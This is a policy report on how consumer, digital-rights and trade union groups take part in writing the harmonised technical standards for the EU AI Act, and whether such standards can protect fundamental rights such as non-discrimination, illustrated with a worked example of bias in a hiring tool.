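# Civil society and consumer groups on fundamental rights in EU AI Act standards

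## How the AI Act relies on standards written by private bodies

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Many of its duties fall on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. The strictest of these duties concern "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide whether somebody gets a loan.

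For such systems, the Act sets general duties, which EU lawyers call essential requirements. For instance, a provider must run a risk management system, and the AI system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The legislators left most of the detail, such as how to measure accuracy or which steps risk management involves, to technical standards. Two private associations write these standards: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering.

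Consumer, digital-rights and disability groups and trade unions dispute this arrangement. They doubt that a technical standard can protect a right such as non-discrimination, and they say the people affected are poorly represented in the bodies that write the standards. The second criticism has reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

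### From the law to the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The formal standardisation request sets out what the standards must cover. The Commission issued one for AI in May 2023, over a year before the Act entered into force, and replaced it in June 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the deadlines as April 2025 and then August 2025, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed both.

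In its published answers on AI standards, the European Commission lists ten subjects that the request covers:

- risk management
- quality and governance of datasets
- logging
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law

Fundamental rights have no separate entry and are addressed through the others, mainly those on risk management and data. The request does not cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. For those, the Commission relies on a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

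JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend as observers, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not write the text or vote. In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission said that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. Outsiders cannot follow this stage closely because ongoing projects are confidential. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details to their national standards body.

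When a draft is ready, the national standards bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC put it out for public enquiry. Anyone with an interest may comment, according to JTC 21 slides in a Council of the EU document. The national bodies then hold a Formal Vote.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC made an exception to speed up the AI standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive enquiry result can skip the Formal Vote. JTC 21 then deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. The enquiry is the last formal chance for a group with no vote to change the text, but on this faster route even a comment that everyone accepts comes too late for the first edition.

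The finished standard goes to the Commission, which checks it against the Act and the request. For AI standards, the Commission has chosen to use its own staff instead of outside consultants, though they use the consultants' checklist. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, with an annex that maps clauses of the standard to provisions of the Act.

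Once a standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system built to it complies with the law, but only for the legal requirements that the standard covers. In *How can standards help consumers trust AI?*, the consumer organisation ANEC describes this presumption of conformity as a reversal of the burden of proof, since the authority has to show that the provider broke the law. A provider may instead demonstrate compliance without following the standard, but at more legal risk.

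The Commission accepts that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, but holds that a draft is not. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection if it thinks the standard does not meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Consumer and rights groups cannot file an objection themselves, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

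The Commission can also bypass the standards bodies. Article 41 of the Act lets it adopt common specifications when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, including when they insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns. These specifications are the Commission's own technical rules and carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications at that stage and could issue guidance to cover the delay, but that it would reconsider if a finished standard failed its assessment.

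### A method made for product safety

The division of labour between law and standards dates from 1985, when the EU adopted the New Approach. Under it, legislation would contain only essential requirements, and European standards would supply the technical detail. This became the normal method for goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. The harm these goods can do is mostly physical injury, and engineers can measure much of what causes it, such as the temperature of a surface or the force a guard withstands.

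With the AI Act, the legislators applied the same method to fundamental rights, the basic rights that everyone can invoke under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. These include privacy, the protection of personal data and non-discrimination. Recruitment software can breach the right to non-discrimination if it marks down applicants because they are women or have a disability. The same scoring software may be lawful in one use and discriminatory in another, so respect for these rights is not a property of a machine in the way that surface temperature is. ANEC and others base their case on this dependence on context.

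The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, illustrates what the transfer involves. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. One process covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. Product engineers have long worked this way, but here the company that sells a recruitment tool also makes the first judgement about how much risk of discrimination job applicants should bear.

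The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could serve for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. It concluded that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems, and it asked for a new European standard instead.

Its own checklist also reflects product law. One criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. This fits poorly with a standard on quality management, which is entirely about how a company organises its work.

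### The groups and their formal rights

Four organisations have an official place in European standardisation. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on the subject, provides for the recognition and funding of bodies that represent interests which would otherwise be thin on the ground. The criteria are in its Annex III, hence the name "Annex III organisations". (The AI Act has an Annex III as well, which lists high-risk uses and has nothing to do with these groups.)

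ANEC represents consumers in standardisation and has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers and leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness. The Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) represents environmental interests and mostly monitors the AI work.

The fourth, Small Business Standards (SBS), represents small and medium-sized firms. It is not a rights group, and some of its firms will have to comply with the standards themselves. This is easy to overlook when officials cite the presence of all four organisations as evidence of inclusiveness. SBS also holds one of the more important posts in the committee, as convenor of the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

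An Annex III organisation may attend meetings, comment on drafts and give a formal opinion on them, but it may not vote. The Formal Vote belongs to the members of CEN and CENELEC, which are the national standards bodies. ANEC can therefore take part in discussions of a draft throughout, but it can affect whether the draft passes only by persuading national bodies one by one.

Several of the critics lack even this status:

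- European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of digital-rights organisations.
- The European Disability Forum is an umbrella body for organisations of people with disabilities.
- BEUC brings together national consumer associations and works mainly on legislation and policy, whereas ANEC specialises in standards.
- Corporate Europe Observatory researches and campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, and it filed the complaint that the Ombudsman took up.

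These groups can comment in a public enquiry or try to place an expert through a national standards body. The Commission names three active participants without Annex III status: 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, which may change the rules. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal aims to speed up standards work and improve the representation of smaller companies. SMEUnited, an association of small businesses, warned in a statement carried in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation.

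### The standards and the deadlines in December 2026

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has completed the whole process. It entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the catalogue entry iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. The national bodies held a Formal Vote on it despite the new shortcut, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC had published the text by the end of July and presented it in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect from 14 October 2026.

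EN 18286 covers how a provider governs, documents and controls a system over its life. The standards that deal more directly with harm to people are still drafts. In mid-2026, CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that the risk management draft was in public enquiry until the end of July and that JTC 21 had circulated a working draft on bias in March. The table combines those reports with Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

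| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry until end of July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | Working draft, March 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development, July 2026 |
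| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development, July 2026 |

On 21 October 2026 European Parliament Research still described every standard except EN 18286 as under development, and there is no report of a second standard reaching the Formal Vote. JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report on assessing impacts on fundamental rights. A technical report sets no requirements, so it cannot create a presumption of conformity.

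The delay in the standards has already changed the law. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. The Parliament adopted a position with fixed dates instead, by 569 votes to 45, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, sets fixed dates. The legislators signed it on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. Its second recital lists the late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

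The rules for uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as employment, education and credit, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The duties will begin on fixed dates, whether or not JTC 21 has finished. A provider with no cited standard to rely on will have to show directly that it complies with the essential requirements. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft that has not entered its enquiry by the middle of December 2026 will miss the first date, unless it skips the Formal Vote.

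## Whether technical standards can protect fundamental rights

ANEC, EDRi and the European Disability Forum set out their objection in a short, undated joint paper, *The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU’s Artificial Intelligence*. They probably wrote it in 2022, about two years before the Act became law, because they discuss a draft Act and describe the Commission's Standardisation Strategy, published on 2 February 2022, as new.

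The groups point out that standards bodies are private organisations, dominated by industry and hard to take part in without money and time to learn the procedures. In their view, these bodies can describe how to carry out a decision that legislators have made, but have neither the expertise nor the remit to interpret a fundamental right. They conclude that harmonised standards should stick to technical performance, documentation and processes, and that the Act itself should be detailed enough to leave standards drafters no political or legal choices.

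The groups also wanted deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to assess its impact on fundamental rights themselves. Many harms depend on where and how somebody uses a system, and a provider cannot foresee them all. The Parliament added such a duty, which became Article 27 of the Act, but it is narrower than the groups wanted. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so an ordinary private employer with a recruitment tool does not have to do an assessment.

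The groups wanted standards to build privacy, data protection and accessibility into products by design. This fits awkwardly with the paper's other requests, because privacy and data protection are themselves Charter rights. The groups seem to have distinguished between carrying out a right and deciding what it requires. Under that distinction, a standard could cover the encryption of applicants' files but could not decide how much unequal treatment amounts to discrimination.

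### Where the groups differ

ANEC was at first more hopeful about standards. In July 2021, it wanted European standards to address European values and fundamental rights specifically, because international standards might not reflect them (ANEC, 2021). It also warned that clear and measurable requirements could be especially hard to write for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) cites a second ANEC paper from that year, which advised against using harmonised standards to define or apply fundamental rights. The two positions are compatible only if "apply" is read narrowly, since privacy by design is hard to describe as anything other than applying a fundamental right.

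The trade unions went further than the joint paper, which dealt only with the AI Act. In a March resolution, ETUC's *Trade unions and the world of standardisation* (2024), they asked the EU to write a "limit to standardisation" into Regulation 1025/2012, so that no European standard would address social issues or fundamental rights. ANEC and EDRi wanted legislators to make the sensitive decisions, while the ETUC wanted many of them left to collective bargaining between unions and employers.

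The ETUC was nevertheless less critical of the AI Act than its resolution suggests. In *Democracy must set the standard* (Social Europe, 2024), its deputy general secretary, Claes-Mikael Ståhl, attacked the International Organization for Standardization's plans for standards on AI and surveillance at work. But he also wrote that the AI Act "gets the order right", because legislators decide first and then leave specific matters to standards. Those matters include managing risks to fundamental rights, which the resolution would have excluded from standards.

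ANEC and BEUC commissioned *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (Micklitz, 2023), a legal study that assumes there is no viable alternative to technical standards and that writing them requires the AI industry's expertise. It still discusses red lines for what a standard may cover and proposes a "Standardisation Governance Act" to reform the system. The study gives Micklitz's own opinion, but the two organisations adopted the name of his proposed act. Their *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) asks the EU to amend Regulation 1025/2012, arguing that the present system is poorly equipped for the risks of AI.

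### Bias in a hiring tool

The joint paper cites Article 10(2)(f), which requires providers to examine their datasets for possible bias, as an example of a provision where standards might stray into interpreting rights. ANEC points out on its *Ongoing and past projects* page that the proposed Act did not define "unwanted bias", so the standards bodies would have to define it.

In an invented example, a provider tests a hiring tool on 1,000 suitable applicants from each of two groups. The tool wrongly rejects 40 people from the first group (4%) and 70 from the second (7%).

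A standard can specify how the test determines who was suitable, what the provider must record, and how large the samples must be. Sample size matters because 4 wrong rejections in one group against 7 in another could easily be chance with 100 applicants per group, but the same gap in rates, 40 against 70, is very unlikely to be chance with 1,000 per group.

The choice of measure affects how fair the tool appears. The same gap can be reported as 3 percentage points, as a 75% higher rate of wrongful rejection for the second group (7% against 4%), or as a pass rate only about 3% lower (93% against 96%). The average error is 5.5%, the same as for a tool that wrongly rejected 5.5% of each group. Gornet and Maxwell found the same problem in measures for facial recognition, where a good average can hide poor results for one group. They expect companies to publish whichever measure makes them look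 best.

No measure can show whether the gap is lawful. Under EU equality law, an apparently neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A court might ask what the job required, or whether the employer could have used a tool with a smaller gap, so the same 3-point gap could be justified for one vacancy but not for another.

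If a harmonised standard declared any gap below 5 points acceptable, the tool would pass, and an authority that thought it discriminatory would have to overcome the presumption of conformity. A rejected applicant could still sue under equality law, since the presumption covers only requirements of the AI Act. But she would be suing a company that had followed an official standard, which is roughly what the groups feared.

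### Who sets the threshold

In this example, Gornet and Maxwell would limit the standard to measurement. They think standards can supply a common vocabulary, a catalogue of fairness measures, and methods for managing risk or assessing impacts. Regulators and judges, rather than standard-setters, should use the information that companies disclose to choose the right definition of fairness for a given use, set an acceptable level of unfairness, and decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Gornet and Maxwell are wary even of harmonised standards that keep to these limits, because using such standards to prove compliance creates pressure to include thresholds.

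This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves a gap. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. If the standard contains no threshold and no judge has yet considered the case, the provider chooses the threshold. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, acknowledges that a standard may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every system. The brief says the standard should instead set criteria for choosing them and require evidence that the choice was appropriate.

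Good criteria would narrow the provider's discretion but not remove it, and for many high-risk systems the provider also carries out the conformity assessment. The maker of the hiring tool could set its own limit at 5 points, document its reasons and pass. More seats for civil society would not necessarily help either, since the Ada Lovelace Institute doubts in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that participation alone can supply the political and legal guidance needed to interpret the essential requirements.

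Marion Ho-Dac, a law professor who also volunteers on France's AI standards committee, sees the provider's position as a reason to bring rights into standards. In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she argues that the Act obliges companies to manage risks to fundamental rights, while the law on those rights works case by case and often after the harm. Engineers therefore need a method they can use before harm occurs. Like Gornet and Maxwell, she does not want standards to set acceptable levels of infringement, so all three would treat the hiring tool in much the same way.

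Ho-Dac accepts many of the groups' criticisms, including industry's dominance and the lack of parliamentary debate. She proposes requiring members of the European Parliament to take part in drafting standards that involve fundamental rights. She also suspects that private organisations readily claim to lack expertise because it lets them avoid the subject. This is awkward for ANEC and EDRi, because a ban on rights in standards might suit the companies they distrust. Those companies would still have their legal duties, but the standards would give their engineers methods only for health and safety.

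Her precedents are weaker than her argument. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, gives only guidance and sets no requirements. EN 17529, on data protection by design, is a European standard, but nobody expected the Commission to cite it in the Official Journal. Neither gives a presumption of conformity, so neither shows what happens when a standard on rights has that legal effect.

The Parliament's draft text of May 2023 came close to the exclusion the groups wanted. According to Ho-Dac, it assigned fundamental rights concerns to the Commission's own specifications instead of harmonised standards. The final Act keeps this approach only as a fallback, in Article 41.

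### The Commission's review and the right to object

The European Commission responds to the charge of private lawmaking by saying that public institutions make the final decision. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of each finished standard before citing it. National governments and the Parliament can then object.

In describing this second safeguard, Ho-Dac cites the right to object in Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, while Gornet and Maxwell write that neither the Parliament nor the member states have a veto. Both are right, because the Commission itself rules on any objection.

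The review deserves more credit. Officials found real faults in the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission turned down an international standard that many companies wanted to use. But Gornet and Maxwell, relying on the legal scholar Martin Ebers, think the Commission lacks the staff and technical means for a thorough check. The Ombudsman has since asked for more transparency.

Even a perfect review would cover only the text of a standard, not the hiring tool itself. Officials could strike out a clause that declared a 5-point gap acceptable, but the provider would still have to judge its own tool, and an authority or a court might judge it later.

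The EU's Court of Justice has made that last step a little easier. In 2016, in *James Elliott*, it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing four of them, partly because people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. Gornet and Maxwell note that the judgment left unclear whether the EU must publish all such standards or only release them on request. A rejected applicant who obtained the standard would still need the provider's test results.

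### Working on the drafts

The final Act kept harmonised standards, and the groups worked on them. Under the ETUC's earlier resolution, the unions oppose standards that intrude on workers' matters but try to shape them if the work goes ahead anyway. CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC’s position on the draft standardization request* reports that the unions had already commented on the Commission's draft standardisation request in June 2022.

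When JTC 21 put the drafts on risk management and quality management to an internal ballot in June 2025, a task force from the union federation ETUC met on 13 June and prepared joint comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes the aim of the comments as strong safeguards for workers but does not list the changes requested. ETUC made a slightly more specific request in 2026, when, according to CEN-CENELEC, it responded to the March working draft of prEN 18283 by proposing extra guidance on mitigating bias. Neither notice reports that JTC 21 accepted a particular proposal.

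With money from the European AI & Society Fund, ANEC recruited nine consumer experts from eight countries to a task force that first met in Brussels in April 2025. That October it ran a training session for civil society on fundamental rights in the AI standards. ANEC says the project was also to produce a checklist for commenting on drafts during public enquiries. In another factsheet, *AI Trustworthiness*, ANEC asks for standards with clear and measurable requirements that ensure a high level of fundamental rights protection. This is much closer to its July 2021 position than to the joint paper.

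The enquiry draft of the quality management standard, prEN 18286, gives some idea of how a standard can cover fundamental rights. In the October 2025 version on the website of ELOT, Greece's national standards body, "harm" includes interference with fundamental rights. Top management must make someone responsible for ensuring that the risk management system addresses risks to those rights. To judge a risk's severity, a provider considers how many people it affects, whether the harm is reversible, and whether children are among those affected. These provisions mostly concern process and documentation, which the joint paper would have allowed.

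Annex A of the draft comes closest to what the groups have asked for. It advises providers to consult the people whom a system may affect, or human rights and civil society organisations where that is impossible. Consultation should begin before design starts and pay particular attention to disadvantaged groups. One suggested purpose is to define which risks are acceptable, so job applicants could have a say in the hiring tool's threshold. But the annex is "informative", meaning that it contains no requirements, so under that draft a provider could consult nobody and still claim conformity. Standards do not record who proposed a clause, so the draft does not show whether ANEC or the ETUC obtained the annex, or whether they tried and failed to make it binding.

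The groups did get an outcome they wanted on international standards. According to an ETUC newsletter, JTC 21 declined in 2024 to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, citing the specific European context. Three years earlier, ANEC had warned against simply adopting international standards. But the Commission also had doubts about them, and it had far more leverage over the committee.

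### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

Those doubts are clearest for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management that the Commission found unsuitable for Article 17. The Joint Research Centre brief explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which for a company can mean an effect on its own goals. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the ISO definition, discrimination is a risk for the maker of a hiring tool because it might bring lawsuits and bad publicity, and the maker could manage that risk by buying insurance. Insurance would not count as managing the risk under the Act, because it does nothing for the rejected applicants.

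Another problem is that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself, while the Act requires attention to each product throughout its life. It also lets a company choose from a list of controls. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the European draft, that a harmonised standard may not leave such decisions to the provider. In that draft, "quality" means compliance with the Act, regardless of customers' expectations.

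Most of the older work remained useful. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had found in its earlier *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements. The draft standard prEN 18286 adapts several clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 and includes a table showing where the two correspond. The episode supports ANEC's original warning about international standards. It also supports Ho-Dac's argument, because a committee that started again from the Act did produce a text centred on the people at risk.

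### Whether the law should wait

Starting again took time, and by autumn 2025 the Commission was considering a delay to the high-risk rules because the standards were late. ANEC (2025) opposed this in a reply to the Commission's call for evidence. It argued that harmonised standards are voluntary, so they cannot be a precondition for legal duties. It added that the risks to consumers already exist and that companies are used to working under rules whose standards are still developing. It blamed the delay partly on the difficulty of the subject, but also on inefficient management and "obfuscation" about what the standards should contain and how to draft them.

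It follows from the joint paper that if legislators make the important decisions in the law itself, companies can obey it without a standard. The enquiry draft of prEN 18286 somewhat supports this by stating that the essential requirements allow conformity assessment even without harmonised standards.

But ANEC also wrote that the Act set out clear principles and obligations, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier complaint that the proposal was vague on fundamental rights and left "unwanted bias" undefined. The maker of the hiring tool can measure its 3-point gap today, but it cannot learn from the Act whether 3 points is too many, which may be an obstacle for a small firm without lawyers. The maker would not find the answer in the kind of standard that ANEC, Ho-Dac, and Gornet and Maxwell would all accept either, and this weakens the case for waiting.

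The legislators postponed the rules anyway, but to fixed dates, so further delay in JTC 21 will not by itself postpone them again.

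## The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 study of civil society participation

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute for data and AI, published a discussion paper by Christine Galvagna on 30 March 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. Galvagna asked whether the Act left a gap in the protection of fundamental rights, whether civil society groups could help fill it by working on the standards, and how policymakers could get more of them involved.

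Galvagna read the Commission's 2021 proposal alongside the EU's rules and handbooks on standardisation. In spring 2022 she interviewed seven people, four of them technical experts: Ansgar Koene of Ernst & Young, David Filip of Huawei's research centre in Ireland, Adam Leon Smith of the company Dragonfly, and James Davenport, a professor at the University of Bath. The other three were Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, Philippe Saint-Aubin, who worked on JTC 21 for the ETUC, and Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress. In June 2022 Galvagna also held an online workshop for groups that took no part in standards work.

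The sample is small and weighted towards the UK. Koene, Smith and Davenport all represented the UK's standards body. The names of JTC 21's experts were not public, and most of those Galvagna identified declined an interview. The workshop drew 25 people, but fewer than half answered the polls. She reports that under a quarter of the groups polled could meet a certain entry requirement, which means two groups at most. JTC 21 had also barely started work. Galvagna calls her conclusions tentative and discloses that she belonged to an ETUC task force on AI. Her legal argument is stronger, because most of it does not depend on the interviews.

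### The regulatory gap

The study's argument starts from the Commission's account of product law, in which legislators settle the political questions and define the essential requirements precisely, leaving only technical questions to the standards bodies. The Commission's handbook gives the maximum permissible exposure to a hazard as an example of something legislators must decide.

Galvagna illustrates this with the EU's directive on recreational boats, which sets maximum noise levels, such as 75 decibels for a boat with a single engine of more than 40 kilowatts. The legislators themselves weighed the peace of people on the shore against the cost of quieter engines, so a standard only has to describe the test, such as where to put the microphone.

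The AI Act sets no numerical limit on a hiring tool's error rate. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". The legislators kept both expressions in the final text.

Galvagna then considers where a provider might look for an answer. The Act refers to the "state of the art", but that describes what engineers can achieve, not how much discrimination an applicant should have to tolerate. The Commission's outside consultants usually needed a degree or experience in the relevant industry, not in human rights law. The planned European AI Board could give advice, but it would have many other duties. International standards were likely to similarly lack legal and policy expertise, since few civil society groups helped to write those either.

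The experts who were to write the harmonised standards did not intend to answer the question either. Koene said his colleagues "dance around" terms such as appropriate accuracy because they feel they have no right to define society's norms. They preferred to write procedures and documentation rules that would let an authority check a system against thresholds the authority had set. If no authority sets thresholds, the decision falls to the provider.

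Davenport's example was software that draws up a shortlist for a job. If 80 men and 20 women apply and the employer wants to see ten people, the program could pick five of each, eight men and two women to match the pool, or some other split. Davenport knew of no UK or EU law that specified which. The program still needs a rule, and he thought it unreasonable to expect a standards committee to provide one that legislators had not supplied.

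The boat directive makes the older system look better than it was, though. Giovannini told Galvagna about an international standard on household appliances in which industry representatives kept the usual surface temperatures, despite evidence from burns hospitals that those temperatures were unsafe. Another group, mainly from five large lift manufacturers, chose a colour contrast for lift buttons that was too low for visually impaired people. In both cases a committee was deciding how much protection people should get, so the problem did not begin with AI.

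Doctors can say at what temperature skin burns, but evidence can't provide a comparable number for AI's effects on fundamental rights. Filip argued that these rights can't be measured on a single scale, and that one right may have to give way to another. He said a committee can work out how to reduce deaths from machinery, but not how much surveillance of workers is acceptable to prevent an injury.

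### Barriers to taking part

Few groups qualify for a formal role. An Annex III organisation needs mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of the member states, a condition that no group at the workshop met. The Commission funds only one such organisation per category. A group with member organisations in at least four countries may also apply to CEN and CENELEC for liaison status. The interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21, ForHumanity, which specialises in auditing AI.

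Other groups have to go through a national standards body, where companies usually outnumber them. Giovannini said that some of these bodies had disregarded contributions from consumer groups because the groups had missed meetings and lost their good standing.

The work also takes a lot of time. Saint-Aubin estimated two to ten hours a month for each standard, with the most in the later stage, when the committee settles comments. He and Filip said a standard takes two to five years, and closer to five in a new field such as AI. At ten hours each, the nine AI Act documents now published or in preparation would need 90 hours a month, over half of a full-time job. Galvagna's estimate is higher, at more than one full-time expert per organisation. None of the groups polled was sure it could spare the time.

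An expert who attends only occasionally has little influence. The civil society interviewees said they had to attend nearly every meeting, starting well before the important decisions, or the others would not take them seriously. Towers, who had many other duties at her union, found the process hard to navigate and called the jargon "a real barrier". She said missing one meeting could mean losing track of the discussion.

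Some of the difficulty came from the groups themselves. Giovannini once asked fifteen organisations in a coalition on AI policy how to reword the Act's ambiguous requirements, and got no reply. Saint-Aubin found that national unions cared more about standards with a visible effect on workers, such as those on health and safety.

The interviewees disagreed about how badly civil society fared once it took part in standard-setting. Saint-Aubin commented on a 60-page standard and found the ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled six years of work by ANEC that changed one line. But Filip said even companies are "lucky" if one to three of their lines survive the editing. If he is right, counting lines is a poor way to measure industry's power. The stories about the lifts and the burns are better evidence because they show who won when interests conflicted.

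Giovannini wanted policymakers either to fund civil society properly or to stop using standards to carry out public policy. Saint-Aubin also wanted more funding but doubted it would be enough, because so few trade unionists were willing and able to do the work.

### Why more participation would not be enough

Most of the technical experts welcomed civil society groups. Koene chaired a group on algorithmic bias at the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards. She said that people without a computing background had prompted the group to add annexes on cultural differences and on different countries' laws. Filip credited Saint-Aubin with shaping the agenda of an ISO group on trustworthiness. He accepted that a broader group takes longer to agree, but thought the result was worth it. Smith was more selective, and would want an expert on homelessness for a banking standard but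 not necessarily one on voting rights.

These examples come from ISO and the IEEE, not from JTC 21, and none involves deciding what a right requires. Giovannini gave a good example of how groups can help without making that decision. A person may need records to challenge a decision, so a standard on record-keeping affects the right to an effective remedy, even though it looks purely technical. A lawyer from a rights group might notice this effect when an engineer would miss it.

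Galvagna therefore thinks that more participation would improve the standards but not close the gap, because the new participants would be joining a committee that avoids the central question. The civil society experts did not want the committee to answer that question either, and Saint-Aubin said that nobody wanted standards to replace law and policy. Davenport saw no point in bringing in groups to interpret "acceptable" risk when neither the law nor society had a working definition.

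Galvagna was writing before most of the drafting took place. Gornet's (2025) doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, reports later interviews with JTC 21 experts. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they could not find the time and money. These accounts from inside the committee support Galvagna's account of the barriers.

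Gornet also found that the drafters were avoiding hard choices about values by keeping the standards general, much as Koene had predicted. Galvagna's interviewees said that they had no right to make such choices, but Gornet attributes the avoidance to technical specialists being confused by the Act's emphasis on fundamental rights and under pressure to deliver on time. She feared that the main standard would largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

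Gornet proposes writing standards for particular uses of AI instead of for all high-risk systems together. A standard for hiring tools could be more specific about data and tests, but its drafters would still have to choose between Davenport's shortlists, and would find it harder to avoid that choice through general wording.

### Wider membership and the October 2026 proposal

The first of Galvagna's five proposals was to add and fund new categories in Annex III of Regulation 1025/2012 for interests such as privacy, fair elections and education. The present list guarantees environmental groups a place in work on AI for schools, but does not guarantee students one. The Commission can adjust the eligibility criteria by itself, but only the legislators can add a category.

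They now have an opportunity to press for change, because the Commission proposed a new regulation on standard-setting on 6 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Participation was one of several motives. The Commission's consultation, to which ECOS (2025) replied, listed balanced participation as a challenge alongside speed, access to standards and influence abroad. The Commission's head of standards policy told a hearing in March that the revision was a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the EU's economic strategy, according to EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026).

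For societal groups, the main change would be a stronger duty on European and national standards bodies to ensure that civil society can take part effectively. EUbusiness reports that the duty would also cover small firms, academics and public authorities. Standards bodies would also have to publish a list of all stakeholders involved in each standard, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from a Greek open-source organisation. This list would have saved Galvagna much of her search for interviewees and would let outsiders check how far companies dominate a committee.

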